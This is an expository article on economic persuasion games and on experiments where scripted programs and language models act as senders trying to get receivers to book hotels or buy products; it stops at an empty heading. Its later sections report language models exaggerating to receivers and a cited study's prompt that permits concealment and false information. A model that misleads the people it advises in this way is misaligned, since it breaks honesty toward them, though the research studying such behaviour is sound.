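# Language Models as Persuasive Senders and Simulated Participants in Strategic Communication Experiments

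## What is a persuasion game, and what does theory predict?

A persuasion game is an economic model of one person trying to talk another into something. One player, the sender, knows a fact that matters to both players. The other, the receiver, doesn't know it, hears whatever the sender chooses to say, and then picks an action. Their interests only partly overlap, so the receiver has reason both to listen and to be suspicious.

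In the usual example, a seller knows whether a product is good or bad, while the buyer knows only how often such products are good. The seller earns the same from every sale, but the buyer gains from a good product and loses money on a bad one, so their interests conflict only when the product is bad. But a seller with a bad product can use exactly the same words as a seller with a good one.

Researchers now also run these games with language models playing one or both roles. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text a user supplies, called the prompt. In these experiments, the prompt contains the rules of the game, the model's role, and what has happened so far.

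Researchers use language models in these experiments in two ways. The first is as the sender, in place of a human seller or a scripted program. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) provides a public framework and dataset of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games in which models play each other and people. The second is as a simulated participant, in place of a human subject. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) simulates receivers in a hotel-booking game to test whether their choices help forecast people's real choices.

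Either way, it helps to know what a calculating player would do. The answer depends mostly on whether the sender can commit in advance to a rule about what to say.

### Cheap talk and babbling

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who cannot commit. The sender learns a number and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk: it costs nothing, binds no one, and the receiver cannot check it before acting. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The equilibria all have the same simple form. The sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the true one falls in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist had some errors, which Kono and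 Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected; the theorem itself was right.)

Suppose, for example, that the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the number, the sender wants one that is higher by an amount b, and each player's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. Exact reports don't work because the sender would always add a bit, but a vague report of "low" or "high" can. If the dividing line is at x, the receiver answers "low" with the midpoint x/2 and "high" with the midpoint (1 + x)/2. A sender whose number is exactly x must find those two answers equally good, which happens only if x = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, "low" covers everything up to 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. Once b reaches 1/4, the "low" interval disappears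 and the messages carry no information. Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, messages can carry more information when the two players' preferences are closer.

In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, no information gets through. The receiver ignores every message, so the sender loses nothing by sending noise, and because the messages are noise, the receiver is right to ignore them. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and in some games it is the only equilibrium, for instance when the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, as a seller who profits from every sale does.

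The seller's problem comes from the particular payoffs in this game, and talk can be useful under others. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticized economists for swinging between assuming that communication resolves everything and assuming that nobody should ever believe it, and rejected both views.

### What commitment is worth

In GLEE, the price is 1, and a product is worth v to the buyer if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The seller gets 1 from any sale and 0 otherwise. Suppose v is 2, so the buyer gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one. Suppose also that a third of the products are good, so the prior is p = 1/3, and that both players know this.

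With no information, buying has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the buyer never buys.

Cheap talk cannot produce a sale in a single round. If some message persuaded the buyer, a seller with a bad product would send it too. Since sellers with good and bad products would both send the message, the buyer's belief that the product is good would remain at 1/3 after hearing it, and the buyer would not buy. The only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. The seller also loses, because even good products go unsold. If the buyer could count on honest recommendations, the seller would sell in 1/3 of rounds and the buyer would earn 1/3 per round on average.

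*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who can commit. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender fixes a rule linking the truth to the message before learning the truth. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must by law report the full result to a judge. The judge thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfectly revealing investigation yields convictions 30 percent of the time. The investigation that maximizes convictions always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent, which raises the conviction rate to 60 percent. The judge knows this but still convicts, because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

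The seller can do the same thing. Let the seller commit to recommending every good product, and each bad product with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the chance that a recommended product is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The buyer pays 1 for something worth v with that probability, so buying is acceptable as long as the probability is at least 1/v. Rearranging gives q ≤ p/(1 − p) × (v − 1). The seller wants q as large as possible, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the seller's policy, as Shapira and colleagues state in GLEE, is q = min{p/(1 − p) × (v − 1), 1}. With these numbers, q = (1/3)/(2/3) × 1 = 1/2.

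It is easier to see in whole products. Out of 300, there are 100 good and 200 bad.

| Seller's policy | Products recommended | Share of those that are good | Products sold | Buyer's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing useful | none, or all | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, and the buyer knows it | 100 | 1 | 100 | +100 |
| Commits to q = 1/2 | 100 good + 100 bad | 1/2 | 200 | 0 |
| Commits to q = 0.6 | 100 good + 120 bad | 5/11 | 0 | 0 |

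At q = 1/2, a recommended product is good half the time, so buying it has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1 = 0, the same as not buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, in which case the seller sells in 2/3 of rounds. A seller who doesn't want to rely on this assumption could set q slightly below 1/2. If the seller raises q to 0.6, buying a recommended product has a negative expected payoff, and sales drop to zero. At q = 1/2, the buyer is no better off than with no information, so the seller gets the whole benefit of the communication.

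The "min" in the formula covers the case where the buyer would buy without any recommendation. If a good product were worth 4, a 1/4 chance of getting one would justify the price. The prior of 1/3 is already higher than that, so the seller could recommend every product.

This policy works only if the seller commits to it before learning whether the product is good. Under the policy, a seller with a bad product must warn the buyer half the time, but a warning earns nothing, while a recommendation earns a sale. A seller who is free to choose will therefore always recommend. The buyer can work this out, so the recommendations lose their value and the game returns to babbling.

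Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more common than it sounds. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favors the accused, medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and schools fix their grading policies in advance. They also prove that a sender without commitment cannot gain more from communicating than a sender with it. So in the example, a sender who sells more than 2/3 of the time over many rounds must be facing buyers who make mistakes.

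### Reputation in place of commitment

Most experiments repeat the game, which gives the seller something to lose by lying. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) works out how much this deters lying in an example with the same probabilities, where a third of the goods are high quality and a committed seller would misrepresent half of the rest. In the paper's model, one seller meets a new customer each round, and customers can look up past messages and reviews.

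Suppose first that reviews always reveal the true quality. The seller recommends honestly, customers follow the advice, and if a recommended product turns out to be bad, customers ignore the seller for a while. A lie brings in one extra sale now, but the seller loses 1/3 of a sale on average in each round of being ignored. A patient seller therefore breaks even on a lie if ignored for three rounds and loses if ignored for four. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the seller sells in 1/3 of rounds, compared with none in one-shot cheap talk.

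A seller who isn't bound by a commitment cannot earn the other third. The committed policy requires lying about some bad products and being honest about others, and an uncommitted seller will do both only if they are equally profitable. The punishment for a lie must therefore cancel the whole gain from it, which leaves the profit on the good products, 1/3 per round. Best and Quigley show that a patient sender can match the committed payoff only if customers observe quality perfectly and the best committed policy involves no randomizing.

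Noisy reviews make honesty less valuable to the seller, because an honest seller sometimes gets a bad review and is punished for it. If a review matches the true quality with probability r, honesty is worth (2r − 1)/(3r) per round to the seller. At r = 0.8 that is 0.25, compared with 0.33 when reviews are always accurate.

*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) reaches the same limit in a model where each false recommendation lowers the sender's payoff by a psychological "lying cost". If receivers know the size of that cost, the sender's average payoff cannot exceed p, however patient the sender is. With commitment and no lying cost it would be 2p, so the gap is again 1/3 against 2/3. The result changes when receivers are unsure of the lying cost. If they think the sender may have a high cost, senders with lower costs can profit by imitating a high-cost sender. As the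 highest cost that receivers consider possible approaches the value of a sale, every type of sender can get close to the payoff it would get with commitment. Pei calls this a proof of concept because it holds for a special class of games.

Sellers can also do better when customers see a coarse summary of the past instead of the full record. Best and Quigley describe a rating service that shows customers only "good" or "bad". A good rating lasts for many rounds, then the service tests the seller's record statistically, and customers do not know when the next test is due. A seller can then lie at roughly the rate it would choose under commitment, still pass the test, and earn arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff. *Persuasion for the long run*, the later journal version, shows that coarse summary statistics can support even full Bayesian persuasion without loss, whereas a complete public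 record often requires punishments that hurt both sides. In GLEE, Shapira and colleagues remark that reputation plays a role similar to commitment when each buyer cares only about the current round, but this depends on the kind of record buyers see and does not follow from repetition alone.

All of this assumes short-lived customers. When the same buyer stays for the whole game, as in the hotel experiments, Shapira and colleagues note that there are often multiple equilibria, which makes behavior hard to predict. Babbling in every round is still an equilibrium. If the game has no fixed end, honesty sustained by the threat of lost trust is also an equilibrium, and so are arrangements in between, with longer or shorter punishments or some tolerated exaggeration.

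If both players know that round ten is the last, the seller has no future trust to protect in that round, so the seller recommends anything and the buyer stops listening. Honesty in round nine then can't earn any future trust either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Strictly calculating players who know that the other is calculating too would therefore babble throughout. Real people don't do this, and a buyer who thinks the seller might simply be honest has good reason to listen. Theory therefore gives a lower bound (babbling) and an upper bound (commitment), but experiments are needed to find where players land between them.

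### The hotel game

*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) turned the model into an experiment with ordinary language. The sender is a travel agent and the receiver is a client. They play ten rounds, each about a different hotel. In each round, the sender sees seven Booking.com guest reviews with their scores, ordered from lowest to highest. The sender picks one review, and the receiver reads its text without the score, then chooses the hotel or stays at home.

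The computer then draws one of the seven scores at random. A receiver who chose the hotel earns that score minus 8, which can be a gain or a loss, and a receiver who stayed at home earns 0. The sender earns 1 point whenever the receiver chooses the hotel. Both players then see the choice, the drawn score and the payoffs. The instructions tell the receiver how the sender earns points.

This game differs from the textbook one in two important ways. The sender must send a real review of the hotel, so it can mislead only by choosing which review to send. The receiver also has no prior, because no one tells the client how good the hotels tend to be. Apel and colleagues state that their game is not Bayesian persuasion and that no existing equilibrium theory covers it.

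They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $2.50 plus a chance of a $1 bonus that rose with the player's points. After exclusions, they had 408 pairs playing one set of ten hotels and 101 pairs playing a second, matched set, for a total of 509 games. Only 816 of the 3,548 people who started in the first group remained, mostly because the others or their partners failed attention checks or dropped out, so the data describe fairly attentive players.

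Average scores in the first set of hotels ranged from 4.17 to 9.77, and six of the ten averaged above 8. A receiver who knew the averages would choose those six and could expect about 5.9 points over the game, compared with almost none from choosing all ten.

#### An equilibrium for a simpler game

To get a theoretical benchmark, Apel and colleagues simplified the game so that both players choose their full strategies at once, with no learning from round to round, and only each review's score matters. The sender picks one of each hotel's scores to show, and the receiver decides which scores to accept. The receiver can't distinguish between hotels shown with the same score, and should accept them if the mean of their average scores is at least 8.

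The sender can exploit this by showing the same score for weak and strong hotels. In their equilibrium for the first set, the sender shows a 9.2 review for five hotels whose averages are 6.66, 7.97, 8.94, 9.19 and 9.54. Together those average 8.46, so the receiver should accept a 9.2. The sender shows a 9.6 for a second group. The receiver can identify only the worst hotel, because its best review scored 6.3. The receiver accepts the other nine and can expect about 4 points. As with the committed seller, the good products make the bad ones acceptable, but here the receiver keeps some of the gain.

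Apel and colleagues call the general idea full pooling. The sender sends a review above 8 whenever the hotel has one, and the receiver accepts whenever the review seems to be above 8. This is a demanding prediction about people, since the exact version requires the receiver to know the whole set of hotels.

#### What people did

Receivers chose the hotel an average of 7.18 times out of ten, more than the six times that would be justified with full knowledge, but well short of nine. About 95 percent of them chose it in at least half of the rounds. They could partly infer quality from the text, and they chose the hotel more often when its hidden score was higher.

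To measure how much senders exaggerated, Apel and colleagues treated the review score closest to the hotel's average as the honest choice and the top score as the limit. For the hotel that averages 6.66, the honest choice is the 6.3 review and the limit is the 9.2 review, so a sender who shows an 8.3 review has used (8.3 − 6.3)/(9.2 − 6.3), or about 69 percent, of the available room. Exaggeration increased as the game went on and was larger for hotels that left more room for it. Over the same rounds, receivers became somewhat less willing to go to the hotel. Either falling trust or greater skill at reading reviews could explain this, and Apel and colleagues leave both explanations open.

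Receivers also reacted to luck in ways that no equilibrium of the simplified game allows. They were more likely to choose a hotel if they had chosen one in the previous round, and less likely if the score drawn in that round was high, even though the next hotel was a different one.

A further experiment tested whether words matter by having sixty new pairs play with numbers alone. The sender saw seven scores and passed one to the receiver. Compared with these pairs, the original senders were more likely to choose a score above 8 for the two mediocre hotels that had one, and the original receivers were more likely to stay at home when the hidden score was below 8. Both differences bring play closer to full pooling, and Apel and colleagues attribute them to language.

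This looks right for the receivers but doubtful for the senders. In a condition reported only in a footnote, senders read the full reviews but transmitted only a number. Around 85 percent of them still chose a score above 8 for those two hotels, nearly the same share as among senders who transmitted text. So reading the reviews seems to have made senders bolder, whether or not they communicated in words.

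#### The later app version

Later work on the game mostly uses different payoffs. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) moved the game to a phone app in which people play the receiver against programs that pick reviews by fixed rules. It kept the ten rounds, the seven reviews and the threshold of 8, but changed the receiver's payoff. The receiver now earns 1 point for choosing a good hotel (one with an average score of at least 8) or avoiding a bad one, and 0 points for a mistake. A player has to reach a target score within one ten-round game to move on to the next sender.

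Under the first payoffs, a receiver who chooses a hotel that averages 7.97 loses almost nothing, while one who chooses a hotel that averages 4.17 takes a large loss. In the app, the two mistakes are equally bad. Staying home no longer guarantees a payoff of zero either, because it is now the right choice only if the hotel is bad. Going is better whenever the hotel is more likely to be good than bad, which is the same break-even point as in the worked example with v = 2. About half of the app's hotels are good, so a receiver who learns nothing from the reviews is close to indifferent between going and staying home.

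The feedback also changed. In the original game, the receiver sees one randomly drawn score, which can be a 9.2 even for a poor hotel. In the app, the receiver learns from the payoff after every round whether the hotel was good, and so can tell immediately when a glowing review described a bad hotel. Best and Quigley's reasoning implies that a reputation for honesty is easiest to maintain in this setting.

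## How do scripted experts play, and which sell most to people?

In the app, the program that sold the most hotels to people always sent the best review, whatever the hotel was like. Players got feedback after every round, so they had plenty of chances to notice the exaggeration and stop listening. The program still sold the most, partly because the game's design meant that players lost little by continuing to book.

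### Four questions and three reviews

A scripted expert is a sender program that picks its message by a fixed rule. Shapira, Apel and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Non-Cooperative Games*, an early version of the app paper, write each rule as a small decision tree. The program starts at the top of the tree with a yes/no question and follows the branch for the answer. The branch leads either to a review to send or to one more question. The tree can draw on only four questions:

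- Is the current hotel good?
- Did the receiver go to the hotel in the previous round?
- Was the previous round's hotel good?
- Has the receiver earned more points than the number of times they have gone to a hotel?

At the end of a branch, the program sends the hotel's best review, its worst review, or its "mean" review, the one with the score closest to the hotel's average.

The fourth question comes down to whether the receiver has avoided more bad hotels than they have gone to. A receiver earns a point by going to a good hotel or by avoiding a bad one. A trip to a good hotel adds one to both sides of the comparison, so those trips cancel out and only the bad hotels matter. A receiver for whom the answer is yes has been hard to fool so far.

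There are three possible rules with no question, one for each review. One question gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 more, because a question matters only if its two answers lead to different reviews. Allowing a second question brings the total to 1,179. Shapira and colleagues stopped at two questions so that a human player could work out what an expert was doing. The rules use only the scores and the history of the game, so a scripted expert never picks a review for its wording.

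They chose twelve experts from this space in two groups of six, and each player met only one group. They looked for rules that differed from one another and suited a sender who wants as many bookings as possible.

### The six experts in the main dataset

*Can Large Language Models Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) gives names to the six experts in the first group, the group most of the players met.

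| Expert | What the rule depends on | What the program sends |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | nothing | the best review |
| Average | nothing | the mean review |
| Honest | the current hotel | the best review if the hotel is good, the worst if it is bad |
| Ambiguous | the current hotel | the best review if the hotel is good, the mean review if it is bad |
| Choice-based Adaptive | the receiver's last choice | a more favorable review after a refusal |
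| Points-based Adaptive | the current hotel and the receiver's points | a review that varies with how well the receiver has done |

Ambiguous is the closest of the six scripted experts to the committed seller in the previous section, who recommends every good product and bluffs about some of the bad ones. Shapira and colleagues say it sends a not-too-negative review for a bad hotel. This must be the one with the mean score, because sending the best review would make the expert Greedy and sending the worst would make it Honest.

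Choice-based Adaptive ignores the hotel's quality and pushes harder after failing to make a sale. The "backward-looking" expert in the second group instead sends the best review after the receiver accepts, to make use of the goodwill, and an average one after a refusal, to protect its reputation. Pushing harder makes sense if a refusal means the last message was too weak, while easing off makes sense if it means the receiver is losing trust.

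Three invented hotels show how much the messages can differ. Each has seven reviews, and the wording is invented too.

| Hotel and its scores | Greedy sends | Honest sends |
|---|---|---|
| A, average 6.9 (5.0, 5.8, 6.3, 6.7, 7.1, 7.9, 9.2) | 9.2: "Two minutes from the station, and the staff were lovely." | 5.0: "No hot water, and the lock was broken." |
| B, average 7.9 (5.4, 7.1, 7.5, 7.9, 8.3, 8.8, 10) | 10: "A perfect weekend. We'd go back tomorrow." | 5.4: "Tiny room above a noisy bar." |
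| C, average 8.9 (6.7, 8.3, 8.8, 9.2, 9.6, 10, 10) | 10: "Spotless and quiet, with a wonderful breakfast." | 10: "Spotless and quiet, with a wonderful breakfast." |

The receiver sees only the words. The right choices are to stay home for A and B and to go to C.

Once a receiver has learned to trust Honest, they only have to tell praise from complaint to get all three hotels right. Hotel B just misses the threshold, but Honest still sends its worst review, so the signal is much clearer than the difference in quality. Greedy praises all three hotels. Its messages still carry a little information, because the best review of a weak hotel may be less enthusiastic than the best review of a strong one, as with hotel A here. But they don't distinguish B from C.

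The Average expert would send reviews with scores of 6.7, 7.9 and 8.8, which are accurate but hard to tell apart from the text alone. The Ambiguous expert would send reviews with scores of 6.7, 7.9 and 10.

### Who played

Shapira and colleagues released the game in the Apple and Google app stores as *Travel or Trouble* and collected data from May 2022 to January 2023. The full dataset has 87,204 decisions by 245 people against the twelve experts. 71,579 of these decisions came from the 210 people who played against the six experts in the table. The other 35 people, who started in December 2022 or later, played against the second group.

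To move on to the next expert, players had to reach a target score of 8 to 10 points, which Shapira and colleagues set according to how hard they themselves had found each expert. Someone who guesses would reach the lowest target, 8 out of 10, about 5 percent of the time (56 out of 1,024 cases) and would need about 18 games per expert on average. The median player in the first group did much better than that, taking 34.5 games to beat all six experts, or about six games per expert.

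But the dataset includes only people who beat all six of their experts. It leaves out anyone who gave up, probably including people who kept believing glowing reviews and never reached the target. The players in the data are therefore likely to be harder to fool than the people who downloaded the app. At least half of these players were students, who received half a point toward a course grade for finishing. Some of the advertisements offered other players entry into a $100 lottery if they finished.

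Playing the same expert repeatedly also seems to have tired people. Shapira and colleagues found that response times fell noticeably in later games. They took this as a sign of reduced attention, so they analyzed only each player's first two games against each expert. The decision counts also suggest fatigue. The median player made 280 decisions in 37 games, but 37 complete games would contain 370, so many games apparently stopped before the tenth round. After three mistakes, a player can no longer reach 8 and has little reason to think hard about the remaining hotels.

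Shapira and colleagues also report that players made more right choices as they got closer to the game in which they beat an expert. They interpret this improvement as learning, and some of it surely is, but some may arise because the average covers different players at each point. Only people who needed more than ten games have a tenth-to-last game, so the early part of the curve comes from the players who struggled most.

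The app's instructions told players that the travel agents "don't always want the best for you" and earn a reward for every booking, which should have made people suspicious from the start. They also said that a lottery based on the hotel's average rating would decide how the vacation turned out, but the paper's scoring rule depends only on whether the average reaches 8. A player who believed in the lottery could blame a bad stay on luck rather than the agent, which would have helped any expert that exaggerated.

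### What people bought

Shapira and colleagues compared the six experts by how often the receiver went to the hotel. Greedy sold the most, both to people and to language models playing the receiver.

They ran the same comparison for bad hotels alone, where every sale is a mistake by the receiver. People went to bad hotels less often than to hotels in general, so they learned something about quality from the reviews or the expert's habits. Across all the hotel data, receivers chose to go 1.4 times as often as they chose to stay home, or about 58 percent of the time. With full knowledge, they would have gone about half the time.

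Greedy, Honest and Ambiguous send the same reviews for good hotels and differ only in what they send for bad ones. If exaggerating made people trust Greedy less, it should have sold fewer good hotels than Honest. Greedy still sold more in total, so its extra sales of bad hotels must have outnumbered any sales of good hotels it lost.

A calculation that was not part of the experiment suggests a narrower conclusion from these results than that people are gullible or that honesty is a poor strategy. It assumes a receiver who learns nothing from the reviews, plays ten rounds under the app's scoring, and picks the better of going everywhere and staying home. The last column gives the number of sales Greedy would make to this receiver.

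| Share of good hotels | Points for going everywhere | Points for staying home | Honest's sales to a trusting receiver | Greedy's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | anything from 0 to 10 |
| 2/3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |

The app, whose 1,068 hotels have a median score of 8.01, is in the middle row. Receivers in that row are nearly indifferent between going and staying home, and Greedy outsells Honest if they go more than half the time. If only a third of the hotels had been good, the same receivers would have done best to stay home every time, and Greedy would have sold nothing.

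The formula for the committed seller gives the same answer. When half the products are good and the buyer's gains and losses are equal, the best share of bad products to recommend is q = (1/2)/(1/2) × (2 − 1) = 1. A seller who could commit to any policy would therefore praise every hotel, roughly as Greedy does. Greedy ranks first, which is close to what the theory predicts for a calculating receiver in this game, so its rank is weak evidence that people are easy to fool.

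The target scores work against Greedy, because a player who goes everywhere averages only five points and almost never advances. Players therefore had a strong reason to look for small differences between glowing reviews. Greedy still came first, which is the more surprising part of the result.

### An expert that plans ahead

A scripted expert chooses each message without accounting for its effect on later sales. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) presents an expert that does account for this, built for the original version of the hotel game, in which the receiver earns a randomly drawn score minus 8. The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It simulates many possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best average result.

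The search uses two models, both trained on the 408 games between people that Apel and colleagues collected. The first, a model of the receiver, predicts whether the receiver will accept a given review. The second, called the value model, predicts how many more hotels the expert will sell from a given point in the game. Both are recurrent neural networks, which process the rounds in order and carry information from one to the next. Their inputs are 42 yes/no features of the review's text, such as whether it praises the staff, and statistics about the game so far, such as how often the receiver has accepted.

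In each round, the expert works as follows:

1. It starts from the history of the game and the new hotel, with seven possible moves, one for each review.
2. It tries out one of the reviews in simulation. The search favors reviews that have done well so far but also spends some time on those it has rarely tried.
3. The receiver model supplies a simulated answer, and the simulated game moves on.
4. When the search reaches a situation that it has not yet explored, the value model estimates the sales still to come. The program uses this number to update its estimate for the review it tried.
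5. After repeating this until a time limit of a minute and a half, it sends the review with the best estimate. The receiver's real answer becomes part of the history, and the next round begins.

So the expert can hold back an exaggerated review now if its models predict that this will lead to more sales later. How well this works depends on how accurate the models are. On new games with new hotels, the receiver model predicted 82.4 percent of people's decisions correctly. People accepted 72 percent of the hotels in the training games, so predicting "accept" every time would probably score in the low seventies. The value model did slightly worse than always predicting the average number of future sales, with a typical error of 1.11 hotels compared with 1.08.

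#### Results against simulated receivers

Raifer and colleagues first tested the planning expert against six artificial receivers, with 1,000 simulated games for each: the receiver model itself, four copies of it with the chance of acceptance shifted up or down by 0.1 or 0.2, and a different model that processes reviews with BERT, an early language model that turns text into numbers. One of the rival experts always sends the highest-scoring review, as Greedy does. The table gives the average number of hotels sold out of ten.

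| Simulated receiver | Planning expert | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver model | 7.12 | 6.77 |
| Acceptance raised by 0.1 | 8.10 | 7.94 |
| Acceptance raised by 0.2 | 8.77 | 8.82 |
| Acceptance lowered by 0.1 | 6.04 | 5.55 |
| Acceptance lowered by 0.2 | 5.02 | 4.46 |
| BERT-based model | 7.04 | 7.82 |
| Average | 7.02 | 6.89 |

The planning expert had the best average of all the text-based experts. An "adaptive liar", which sent the best review until the receiver first refused and more modest reviews after that, averaged 6.55. An expert that picked reviews at random averaged 6.53, one that always sent the median review averaged 6.45, and one that followed the Honest rule averaged 6.25.

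This test favors the planning expert, because five of the six receivers are the model it plans with or shifted copies of that model. Against the sixth, a different kind of model based on BERT, Greedy sold over three quarters of a hotel more than the planning expert. The mismatch between models doesn't fully explain this gap. When Raifer and colleagues had the planning expert plan with the BERT-based model instead, it sold that receiver 7.23 hotels, compared with Greedy's 7.82. The weak value model may also contribute.

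They also present evidence that the expert adapts to its receiver by sending higher-scoring reviews to receivers who accept more readily. The effect is tiny. On a scale from 0 (a hotel's lowest score) to 1 (its highest), the average review went from 0.483 for the strictest receiver to 0.491 for the most lenient.

For low-scoring hotels, 92.5 percent of the reviews the expert sent praised the location, and just over half praised access to the metro. For high-scoring hotels, praise for the staff was the most common theme. This suggests that the program found a poor hotel sells best on its surroundings, but the pattern could simply reflect the reviews available, since guests at a poor hotel may have little else to praise. The test also used only ten hotels.

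#### Results against people

Raifer and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, half of whom played against the planning expert and half against Greedy. Greedy sold an average of 8.03 hotels and the planning expert 7.44. They report that the human senders in Apel and colleagues' experiment averaged 7.36.

Greedy did better than the planning expert with people, and so did its receivers, who averaged 2.21 points over the game compared with 1.03 for the planning expert's receivers. In the simulations, by contrast, experts who sold more generally left their receivers worse off.

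Most of the gap comes from receivers who accepted nearly everything. Half of Greedy's receivers took nine or ten hotels, compared with 30 of the planning expert's 100. Among the rest, sales were almost equal, at 6.60 for Greedy and 6.51 for the planning expert. Raifer and colleagues describe these remaining receivers as the people who considered the hotels more carefully, and conclude that the two experts perform similarly with them. That comparison is unfair to Greedy, because a sender is trying to get people to accept nine or ten hotels, and leaving those people out removes Greedy's biggest successes.

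The planning expert sold the four hotels with the lowest averages, where a receiver should expect to lose points, more often than Greedy did. Greedy sold the other six more often, and five of those had a review with a perfect 10 to send. As in the app, a receiver who accepts every hotel in this game does no worse on average than one who refuses every hotel, so both of Greedy's wins against people came under conditions that favor it. A set with more weak hotels would remove that advantage and include more of the hotels that the planning expert sells better than Greedy does.

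## How is a language model set up to play the sender?

When a language model replaces a scripted expert, the experimenter describes the game in words and lets the model choose the message. The wording affects how to interpret the results. A model that praises a bad hotel may be maximizing its payoff, but it may also have misunderstood the rules or responded to an unintended hint in the prompt.

### What goes into the prompt

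In GLEE's published instructions, the player is Alice, who is trying to sell products to Bob for $100 each. A third of the products are high-quality, and Bob knows this. A high-quality product is worth $120 to him and a low-quality one is worth nothing. Each of the 20 rounds opens with a line telling Alice whether the product is high-quality or low-quality and a request for a message to help Bob decide whether to buy it. Alice can send any message, and Bob decides based only on that message. He learns the quality when the round ends. Shapira and colleagues gave people the same instructions with the player's own name in place of "Alice".

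With these numbers, the seller cannot mislead Bob often, because Bob gains $20 on a good product and loses $100 on a bad one. The formula for the committed seller gives q = (1/3)/(2/3) × (1.2 − 1) = 0.1, so even a seller who could commit should recommend only 10% of the bad products. GLEE has 360 versions of the persuasion game, with different priors, product values and prices, and the experimenter can calculate this limit for each.

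The role given to the model may or may not include a description of the sender's character. GLEE calls Alice a seller and adds nothing about her character. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) casts the model as a senior professor writing recommendation letters and calls the professor "a self-interested rational player". This is closer to the sender in economic theory, but the results then apply to a model that was told to be selfish.

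GLEE's persuasion game leaves the seller's payoff mostly implicit. In the formal game, Alice earns the same from every sale, but the instructions state only that Alice is trying to sell. In GLEE's negotiation game, the seller has the explicit goal of earning as much money as possible. A model that gives honest advice in the persuasion game might therefore see that as its job, especially since it is asked in each round for a message to help Bob.

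In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the sender's payoff and the wording of the prompt affect what the sender reveals. They used Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to be b higher than the true number. Eight models played the sender, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one called it an advisor and stressed honesty. The choice of prompt had a negligible effect, but raising b had a small one. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing about the number) to 1 (it fully reveals the number), the average fell from 0.996 at b = 0 to 0.815 at b = 0.12. In the most informative equilibrium, it would have fallen to 0.183.

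But none of the three prompts states whether the receiver knows b. The models mostly announced the true number plus b. A receiver who knows b can subtract it, so the exaggeration achieves nothing, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues count these messages as almost fully revealing. But a receiver who takes the announced number at face value will choose the action that the sender wants. The same message could therefore be a transparent convention or an attempt to fool a trusting listener, and stating in the prompt whether the receiver knows b would help to distinguish the two. In the hotel app, customers knew that the agent earned a reward for every booking, so a sender prompt for that game should include the fact that they knew.

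The seller's knowledge of the buyer also affects the results. In half of GLEE's versions, Alice doesn't know what a good product is worth to Bob, so she can't calculate how much bluffing he should tolerate. When sellers could send only a yes/no recommendation to a long-lived buyer, hiding this value lowered the rejection rate for bad products by 13.4 percentage points and the sale rate for good products by only 3.2 points.

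The history of past rounds gives the seller a reputation to protect. In GLEE, a long-lived buyer and the seller both see the full record. If a new buyer arrives each round, that buyer sees only two percentages: how often earlier buyers bought, and how often they bought a bad product. Shapira and colleagues chose this summary to keep prompts short and make the game easier for people. Because it omits the seller's recommendations, a warning that prevented a bad purchase looks the same as a lie that the buyer didn't believe. Honest warnings therefore don't improve the seller's reputation with later buyers. In Best and Quigley's model, by contrast, the rating service tests the seller's honesty.

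GLEE neither encourages nor forbids misleading the buyer. Li and colleagues explicitly permit deception, and their prompt lists concealing, confusing and providing false information among the professor's options. They did not isolate the effect of that permission, so it's unclear how much of the lying in their games depends on it. Comparing GLEE's versions can't show this either, because they vary the game and not the style of the instructions. The *GLEE Competition*, which the Association for Computational Linguistics announced for August 2026, left the design to the entrants, who could run their own agents live against other agents and people.

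Experimenters can easily limit a model's reasoning by accident. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked for only the message, with no explanation. Four of their models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the other four had to answer at once. In a further test where the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and on b, and the other models almost never did. The reasoning models may have done better because they are more capable or just because they had more room to calculate. A test that let the other models write out their working first could separate these explanations.

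### Picking, recommending and writing

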